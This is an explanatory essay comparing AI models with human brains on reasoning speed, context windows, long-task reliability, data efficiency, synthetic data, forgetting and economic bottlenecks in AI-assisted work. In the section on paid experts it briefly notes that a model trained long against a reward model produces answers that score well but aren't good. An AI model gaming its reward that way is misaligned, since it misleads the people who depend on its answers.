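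Larger models rely on written working too. He and colleagues let several open models reason about mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, the school competition described earlier. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing them. Sentence order matters little at that stage because the reasoning usually already contains the answer, and the model only has to find it in the last pass.

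These results show how much accuracy the models lose without their working, but not that every problem needs it. Developers trained these models to reason at length, and a model trained to answer immediately might keep more of its accuracy. Larger models also solved more problems without working. The share of MATH-500 problems solved this way ranged from 13% to 33%, and the largest model solved the most.

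### What written reasoning costs in time and money

A model that writes out its reasoning has to finish each forward pass before it can start the next. The main limit on the speed of each pass is usually memory. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a model with 10 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 10 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory, and the model needs all its weights for every token. For a single user, the shortest possible time per token is therefore

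(10 × 10⁹ bytes) / (3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.003 seconds

or 3 milliseconds, which is about 330 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the processor would only spend longer waiting for weights. The limit applies to writing more than to reading. All the tokens of a user's question are available from the start, so one pass can process many of them together.

The model is still fast by human standards. At two tokens per word and 5 bits per word, 330 tokens a second is about 825 bits a second, about 80 times the rate of an expert typist. If the model has 40 layers, each layer takes about 75 microseconds per token, while one neuron takes several milliseconds.

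Long reasoning uses up much of this advantage. A user waits at least 30 seconds for a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent and serves nobody else, the answer costs about 2.5 cents. A million tokens, roughly what the one-way-street problem might need for an input of 1,000, would take 50 minutes and cost $2.50. Batching requests from several users lowers the price per token but tends to lengthen the wait, because each pass then involves more computation.

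A company can reduce the wait by dividing the weights among several chips that read them in parallel. With ten chips the minimum falls to 0.3 milliseconds in theory, but the chips have to exchange results at every layer, so the real gain is smaller. Engineers can also keep the weights in the faster memory on the processor, but the H100's largest on-chip store holds only 50 megabytes, a two-hundredth of what this model needs. Olin-Ammentorp notes that even chips the size of a whole silicon wafer may need extra memory outside. A third method is to have a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, which works best when the text is predictable enough for most of the predictions to be right.

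### The context window as working memory

A context window of a million tokens holds at least 500,000 words, far more than the seven items often cited for human working memory, and the model can look up any of them at each step. But a model writing at 330 tokens a second would fill the window in 50 minutes, even if it read nothing. Agents that work for longer therefore have to summarise older text or save notes in files, and a summary may leave out a detail that later turns out to matter.

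Long contexts also slow a model down, because it must read more stored data for every new token. At a quarter of a megabyte per token of context, as in the earlier example, 100,000 tokens add 25 gigabytes to the 10 gigabytes of weights. The minimum time per token rises from 3 milliseconds to almost 11.

A model may also fail to use what is in its window. Attention gives every earlier token a score s and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to eˢ. Suppose one relevant token has a score of s and N irrelevant ones have scores of 0. The relevant token's share is

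eˢ / (eˢ + N)

A relevant token with a score of 7 gets 52% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0, but only 0.1% among a million. Keeping half the attention would take a score of almost 14. This loss isn't inevitable, because networks can learn to widen the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, and can split the work among many attention units. But picking out one fact becomes harder as the text grows, especially if much of the other text looks relevant.

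He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a verbal version of the reordering problem, in which they had to work out which way an object faced after a series of rotations. Qwen3-32B, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026, was right 62% of the time with 4 rotations and 29% with 8. Beyond 8 it never scored above 7.5%, even when it could finish its reasoning. These problems filled only a small part of the context window. The prompt had to explain the effect of every rotation, so longer problems meant more text as well as more steps, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

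### Errors over long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%. Tests can limit this buildup of errors, roughly as restoration limits the buildup of noise in a digital signal. If tests catch nine mistakes out of ten and the model corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 90%.

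Qwen3's scores fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. A score of 62% on 4 rotations implies that each step succeeds about 89% of the time. At that rate, the model would score 38% on 8 rotations and 24% on 12. Its actual scores were well below these, so each step evidently became harder as the problem grew.

METR's time horizons allow a similar check on more realistic work. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success on a task of length t is

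P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon and both lengths are in human working time. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. METR's original set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than a constant error rate implies. The most likely reason is that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model well, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, and the error rate is constant within each half. For the whole set, the 80% horizon is 22 minutes and the 50% horizon is 2 hours 20 minutes, more than six times as long. With a single constant error rate, it would be three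 times as long. The model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones because tasks of the same length can suit it well or badly. Models may also correct some of their mistakes, which would make the error rate vary during a task.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, given earlier, fit this explanation. The agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If their error rate were constant, they would complete about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. This is weak evidence, because the longer tasks may have been of a different kind.

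A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how far anyone can rely on a model. Even with a constant error rate, a model with a 40-hour horizon, about the longest in METR's November 2026 update, would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. If the pattern of Opus 4.5 still holds, the real figure is shorter.

METR also warns that its measurements are uncertain. Its revised task set of January 2026 raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a correction to its statistical method in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it called any figure above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The latest figure of forty hours is far above that, so its reliability depends on METR's supply of longer tasks. The steep rise since Opus 4.5 is much larger than these corrections, but the exact length of the newest horizons is too uncertain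 to base plans on.

### What money can relax

Money can buy a model faster memory, more written reasoning, room for a longer context and repeated attempts. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 94%. The actual chance is often lower because copies of a model share its faults. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests but usually not with a business strategy.

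Adding more chips doesn't speed up steps that depend on waiting for the outside world. Suppose a project takes an agent 40 hours, with 30 spent writing and reasoning and 10 spent waiting for tests that run at a fixed speed. Making the model ten times faster reduces the total to 13 hours, and no increase in the model's speed can bring it below 10. Spending on research and training may improve a model's accuracy over long inputs and its judgement about which approach to take, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

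People have fewer options. They can extend their working memory with paper and computers, and an organisation can hire more of them, but each person still thinks deliberately at about the same rate. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

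## How much data does each need, and who supplies it?

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train recent language models on tens of trillions of tokens. People often cite this gap as evidence that brains have a better way of learning than AI systems. The strength of that evidence depends on what the extra text teaches a model and what children get from sources other than words.

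### The size of the gap

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. It cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. At the upper rate, a child has heard 100 million words by about age 14. Other estimates are higher. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, which gives 100 million in nine years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of 350 million for a person of college age.

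The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, the allowance used earlier, the ratio to a child's 100 million words is

(33 × 10¹²) / (2 × 10⁸) = 165,000

A child who heard 7 million words a year would need 2.4 million years to hear that much. Using 350 million words instead lowers the ratio to about 47,000 to 1.

However, DeepSeek's model learned far more from its text, including programming and university mathematics, than any child learns from speech. To find out how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns, researchers have to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

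### Models trained on a child's share

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, has one track for models trained on up to 100 million words and another for up to 10 million. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

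A model can therefore learn most of this grammar from as many words as some children hear in a year and a half. Much of the 165,000-fold difference must be needed for other things, such as knowledge and reasoning.

The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move the main clause's "can", not the earlier "is". Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on such questions, and that more text didn't help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

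Meaning is harder still for these models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, when their own model ranked first. Ten leading entries scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of individual children's home recordings made acceptable progress on grammar as the amount of text grew, but improved more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

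Small models also can't learn a new task from a few examples in the context window, an ability that makes large models useful. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that this ability did not emerge reliably in models trained on 100 million words. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A large model can pick up a new word from one sentence, but only after training on many times more words than a person hears in childhood.

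The contest gives models some advantages over children. Models may go through the same text ten times, and they receive separated words instead of a stream of sound. The 2024 winner also took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so it benefited indirectly from far more words than the contest allows. These advantages make the models' remaining failures more informative.

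### Children learn faster as they grow

Vocabulary gives another way to compare the two. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In his model, a child's chance of saying a word is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where δ is the word's difficulty and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age t as κ log t, plus terms for the child's learning efficiency and waking hours. If κ is 1, every hour of speech contributes equally to learning. If it is greater than 1, later hours contribute more.

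Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If half of children say a word at 20 months, about 55% would say it at 24 months with κ = 1, compared with 88% with κ = 11. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a zoo visit.

Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had κ values around 1, so their learning did not speed up. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve as the brain matures, and because they use the language they know to work out what new words mean. The finding comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, and some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking. It also applies only to learning during training, and a large model's use of a new word in its context window looks more like the example of the preschooler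 and the ibex.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

A common explanation for the gap is that children learn from much more than words. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* presents computer scientist Yann LeCun's version of this argument, in which a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone as all the text on the internet contains, about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child is awake for roughly 16,000 hours by that age, or 58 million seconds, so the estimate implies about 1.7 megabytes a second. The words the child has heard would fill a few hundred megabytes as text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the visual data.

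The estimate depends on where one counts. The cone cells of one eye have a capacity of about 200 megabytes a second, as given earlier, and counting there would make the total more than a hundred times larger. Most of the data is also repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. A count of raw bytes doesn't measure how much of the data a child learns from.

Blind children provide a better test, because they get no visual input. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared 40 children blind from birth with 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children's vocabulary was about half a year behind. *The Interdependence of Vocabulary & Morphosyntax Development in Blind and Sighted Children* reports a similar delay in grammar, but no difference between blind and sighted children with equally large vocabularies.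 The delay doesn't seem to last. Campbell and colleagues cite studies in which blind adults did as well as sighted adults on many language tasks and were faster on some.

Blindness delays children's language by six months, a much smaller effect than we would expect if vision supplied most of the data they need to learn it. Blind children do say fewer highly visual words early on, such as "blue" and "see", according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025). The evidence suggests that children can learn language without vision, but because blind children still hear, touch and move, it doesn't show how much the senses contribute together. LeCun's argument is also about understanding the physical world, and the small models' near-chance scores on everyday actions support that part of it.

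Adding pictures to a model's training has not closed the gap so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no contest entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence, because very few teams entered and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

### What a genome can hold

Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, as The Transmitter's column argued. The size of the genome limits what it could have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits:

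3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

By the earlier estimate, the brain's synapses could store at least 59 terabytes, about 76,000 times as much as the genome. Even a list of which neuron each synapse connects to would be far too long for the genome, since identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 36 bits. The genome therefore has to contain general rules for growing a brain. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist quoted earlier, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The Transmitter's column suggests that engineers could build a similar bottleneck into artificial networks, so that a compact set of rules generates a network that learns from less data.

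General rules can still greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes brain cells that map an animal's position in space. Some of these cells' activity patterns appear before the animal has explored anywhere, so experience only has to fit an existing map to the world. Similarly, a child who starts out expecting grammatical rules to depend on sentence structure would need few examples to learn to form questions. In tests of such expectations, most models entered in the BabyLM challenge tended towards surface rules, such as whether "the" comes before "a", rather than grammatical ones, such as the form of the main verb.

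The genome is large enough to hold such a bias. At 5 bits a word, all 100 million words a child hears contain only about 63 megabytes of information, so the genome has room for a lot of help with language even though it also has to build the rest of the body. A bigger difficulty is that language is very recent compared with 500 million years of animal evolution, so natural selection had little time to prepare brains for grammar in particular. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must nevertheless have inborn constraints specific to language. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither refute this, because they fail at exactly the constructions on which the argument rests, nor prove it, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

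### Choosing what to learn from

Children also influence what they experience. A toddler can point at a dog and wait for someone to name it, while a language model learns from data its developers collected. Pezzulo and colleagues call this kind of training passive, because someone other than the learner selects the data.

A learner that chooses its data could learn more efficiently, because it learns nothing new from most sentences. The BabyLM contest offers some support for this. Bazin and colleagues report that ordering text from simple to complex brought no consistent benefit, whereas methods that respond to the model's own predictions had a substantial effect. One winner in 2025 concentrated on the words its model predicted worst. It scored 58.3 on the language tasks in the 10-million-word track, a small gain over the best baseline's 57.3.

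Interaction with a teacher has worked less well. In the best 2025 entry of this kind, a small model completed stories and a larger one graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report that it scored 54.4, well below the 63.0 of the best text-only baseline with the same word limit. But a model that grades stories is very different from a parent who can see what a child is looking at. Tailored speech also can't be essential for children, since a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, found that adults rarely speak directly to young children.

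These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much of the gap each accounts for. The evidence on grammar supports inherited biases more than vision, while physical common sense probably depends more on the senses and on acting in the world.

### How much human text is left

Developers have made up for models' inefficient learning by training them on more text, but the supply is finite. Olin-Ammentorp lists the growing scarcity of new training data among the main problems of modern AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text. They put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026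 and 2032.

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If developers doubled the size of their training sets every year, they would reach that estimate in just over three years, within the forecast period. They would reach the low end of the range in less than two years.

Running out of public text would end one way of improving models, though existing models would not get worse. Developers would have to get more from each document or find data elsewhere. Private messages and company records contain a lot more text, but their owners may refuse to share them.

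### Paid experts

Reading public text teaches a model to continue a document, which isn't the same as answering a question well. Developers therefore add further training, and much of the data for it comes from people they pay. Some write model answers. Others compare two answers from the model, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

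P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches what people chose. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The reward model can then grade millions of answers that no person has read.

A small amount of human judgement can greatly improve a model's answers. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, about 40 contractors supplied examples and rankings. People preferred answers from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 already contained much of the knowledge but had not been trained to use it in the way people wanted.

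As models improve, ordinary contractors can no longer tell which of two answers is better, so companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard tasks and marking schemes. If a task takes an expert three hours at $100 an hour, 10,000 tasks cost $3 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run. Finding people who can reliably judge work close to the limit of their own field is harder than paying them. A reward model also reproduces its graders' blind spots, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

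### Text written by models

Models can write their own training text, known as synthetic data. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distils them into a single model, which trains on answers it writes itself. This gives the single model abilities that the specialists already have.

Training repeatedly on a model's output can also destroy information. Suppose a model uses a rare word at its correct frequency of one in a thousand. If the model writes 1,000 words, the chance that the rare word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on that sample won't learn it, and neither will later models trained on the new model's output. Variety in general can shrink in a similar way. If each generation estimates the spread of a bell curve from 100 samples of the previous one, the usual estimate of variance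 shrinks by an average of 1% each time. After 100 generations, an average of 37% of the original variance is left.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that a small language model got worse when each generation was trained on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when each generation's training data included a tenth of the original human text.

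Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. They analysed linear regression, a simple form of curve fitting, and found that the error after n generations grows in proportion to n if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates instead, the error grows as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value. Experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. The two papers are consistent, because they describe different ways of handling data. The reply is closer to what developers do, although it assumes that they keep a good store of human text, and finding new human text gets harder as model output fills the web.

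A good source of data has to do more than avoid collapse. A model can rephrase a fact in many useful ways, but it can't find out who won yesterday's election by generating more text. To improve on its own output, it needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Problems with automatic checks

In some fields, such a check takes almost no effort. A program can compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run tests on code, or verify each step of a formal proof. People then have to supply only the problem and the check, and the model finds solutions by trial and error.

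DeepSeek uses group relative policy optimisation for this kind of learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need a steady supply of problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current model.

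In board games, a program can solve this supply problem by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Given only the rules, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The rules determined who won each game, and the opponent was always about as good as the learner, so the difficulty rose as the program improved.

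Few other activities have all these features. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. A program may pass every test and still be unpleasant to use. When a check covers only part of what people want, more training on it improves that part and may harm the rest.

### Why the weights stay frozen

Most models stop learning when their developers release them. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned before. This can happen even in a network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first task is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. Suppose training ends with both weights at 0.5. The second task is to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training on the second task alone reduces w₁ to 0. The network now outputs 0.5 on the first task instead of 1.

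Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training that alternates between the tasks would find them. The network has enough capacity for both, but training on one task at a time does nothing to preserve performance on the other. In a large model, each weight contributes to a huge number of abilities, so developers can't easily predict what an update will damage.

Developers also have practical reasons to freeze weights. They test a model before release, and the results might not hold for a model that keeps changing. Users could teach it falsehoods or extract what it had learned from other users. If each user had a separate version of all the weights, a data centre could no longer batch their requests efficiently.

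Brains learn at several speeds. Olin-Ammentorp describes memories that form in seconds, knowledge that people integrate during sleep, and skills that improve over days or months. During rest, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays sequences of activity from earlier experience. Pezzulo and colleagues link this replay to the strengthening of memories elsewhere in the brain. Engineers use a similar technique, also called replay, when they mix old examples into new training data. It works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

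Other methods limit which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by only 11% when training changed just the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. The last result is progress, though a person who learns some new facts doesn't lose a tenth of the old ones.

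Yang and colleagues tried to protect old abilities directly, by training their model to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text while it trained on harder examples. This beat ordinary continued training from the same starting point, and the overall score rose from 42.02 to 42.25. In smaller experiments, they also found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items yet fail to apply the same skill to new ones, so tests that repeat old questions can miss some of the forgetting.

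By 2026, leading models still relied mainly on the context window and saved notes to retain what they learned in use. DeepSeek, whose models can read a million tokens at once, describes online learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, as a future paradigm. Within a single project, a long context serves much of the same purpose. It is less suited to a skill that takes months of practice, because the model has to reread its notes each time and its weights don't change.

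### Where AI still depends on human data

Dependence on human data is falling fastest where a machine can easily check the result. In board games, people now need to supply only the rules. In competition mathematics, formal proof and much of programming, people still provide the initial training text, many of the problems and the definition of success, but models generate a growing share of the worked solutions. These are also the fields where a company can most directly turn spending on chips into better training data.

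The need for outside data persists where people have to judge the answer or the result arrives late. People have to say whether a story is moving or a legal argument persuasive, and a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Research design also needs human judgement. METR's staff had to read the models' proposed tests to discover that none was useful. Reward models can extend such judgements to more answers, but people have to supply new ones when tastes change or a new kind of question comes up. Facts about recent events and the results of physical experiments must also come from outside the model.

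Models of small languages depend on people for a simpler reason: so little text exists. BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate text and speech in 45 languages, has 100 million words for each of the best-supplied languages but only a million for each language in the lowest group. Models can transfer some of what they learn from one language to another and can generate as many sentences as needed, but only people who speak the language can judge whether those sentences are right.

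## Which inputs must still come from outside AI?

Besides text and human judgement, an AI system needs chips, electricity, a building to house it and people to keep it running. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, puts each silicon wafer through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines needed for the finest patterns. Other companies make the memory, and a step called packaging joins it to the processor in one unit. The finished chips also need repair and replacement. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the run about once every three hours.

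AI also needs outside inputs other than equipment. A model can propose a new drug, but somebody has to run laboratory experiments to find out whether it works. Companies need legal permission to build a data centre, connect it to the grid or sell a medical product. People decide what an AI system should do and whether it has done it. AI already helps with many of the outside inputs, including chip design and code checking, but it doesn't yet supply any of them without people.

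### How organisms get their inputs

Living things also depend on outside inputs. The human body can't make vitamin C or nine of the amino acids it needs, and it breathes oxygen that plants and algae release. A newborn dies without care. An adult who had learned nothing from other people would not know how to make a fire or which mushrooms to avoid.

A body turns food into its own parts, whereas the chips in a data centre use electricity to calculate but don't turn any of it into new chips. The body replaces the lining of the gut, for example, every few days without outside maintenance. Biologists call this continuous self-making autopoiesis.

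However, a brain is a fairer counterpart to an AI model than a whole body is, and a brain can't feed itself either. It relies on the heart, lungs and gut. The closest counterpart to a self-maintaining body is the whole AI industry, including its suppliers and employees. The industry repairs itself and makes its own parts, but people do much of the work. How fast it could grow with less human work depends on what happens when AI speeds up only some tasks.

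### Amdahl's law

A faster model could not cut the 40-hour project described earlier below its 10 hours of waiting. The general rule goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 9.9, and no AI speed could raise it above 10. Extending AI to more of the work helps far more. If AI did 99% of the work at the original 100-fold speed, the project would be about 50 times faster.

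The share of work that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, assumes that this share falls by a fixed percentage with every 1% improvement in AI technology. If the share started at 10% and halved every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year, from 10 times to 20 and then 40. The model deliberately leaves out limits on computing power, so it describes only how AI might replace human thinking.

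### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed, but people can often change how they do a job. If code becomes almost free, a company might build five versions of a product and keep the best, which takes less planning than getting one version right. Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity production function. Suppose AI multiplies one input by a factor A while the scarce input stays the same. Output then grows by a factor of

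[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ is the initial weight of the abundant input. If θ is 0.9, a 1% increase in that input raises output by about 0.9%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is close to zero for left and right shoes, and high for two brands of petrol. The table shows the growth in output when θ is 0.9.

| Elasticity σ | Abundant input × 100 | Abundant input × 10,000 | Ceiling |
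|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 63 | 4,000 | None |
| 2 | 83 | 8,100 | None |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law because the two formulas are identical at that value. When the elasticity σ is below 1, the scarce input is essential and output has a ceiling of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), however much of the other input AI supplies. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can therefore expect very different results if one thinks σ is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2. The elasticity also tends to rise with time, since people can redesign a process over ten years in ways they can't in one.

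### Evidence from software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record every stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

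| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of production functions, each combining the previous stage's output with effort at the current stage. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that elasticity, even unlimited code could not by itself double the next stage's output unless code's initial weight in that stage's production function was at least 0.875.

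The drop from 17.3 to 3.9 may be partly due to the measure, because AI tools can write longer code than a person would for the same task. Releases may also have become larger, which a count of releases would miss. The estimate of σ depends on the simplifying assumption that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. App stores provide a separate check. The number of new apps rose in most of the four stores in the study, but the total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. Either the extra apps were poor or customers need longer to find them.

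*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company over 28 months, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with practice. The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

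The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo changes at the same rate as before, which suggests that lighter human review did no obvious harm, although this measure includes only mistakes that someone noticed. He and colleagues also found hardly any gain in old code. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited AI use.

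The company's experience partly supports the bottleneck argument, because review became scarce as soon as code became plentiful. But the company replaced much of that review with software within months. Neither study assigned AI tools at random, and randomised trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reports that its earlier trial found a 20% slowdown among experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools. In a follow-up, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR considers the new data unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI.

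### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI research needs people to think of ideas and computing power to test them. If AI could do the thinking, a company could have millions of AI researchers, but they would all share the same chips. Whether progress would speed up depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. On this measure, σ was 2.58, well above 1.

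The second version of the analysis counts only experiments near the scale of the largest models, because some ideas work in a small network but fail in a big one. The number of these experiments a company can run is roughly its research computing divided by the computing needed to train its largest model, so if both double, the number stays the same. The largest models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

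The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. An error in that figure would distort the results only if the true ratio changed. A later estimate puts 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing into experiments and only 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The definitions may differ, but the size of the gap shows that outsiders don't know this ratio well.

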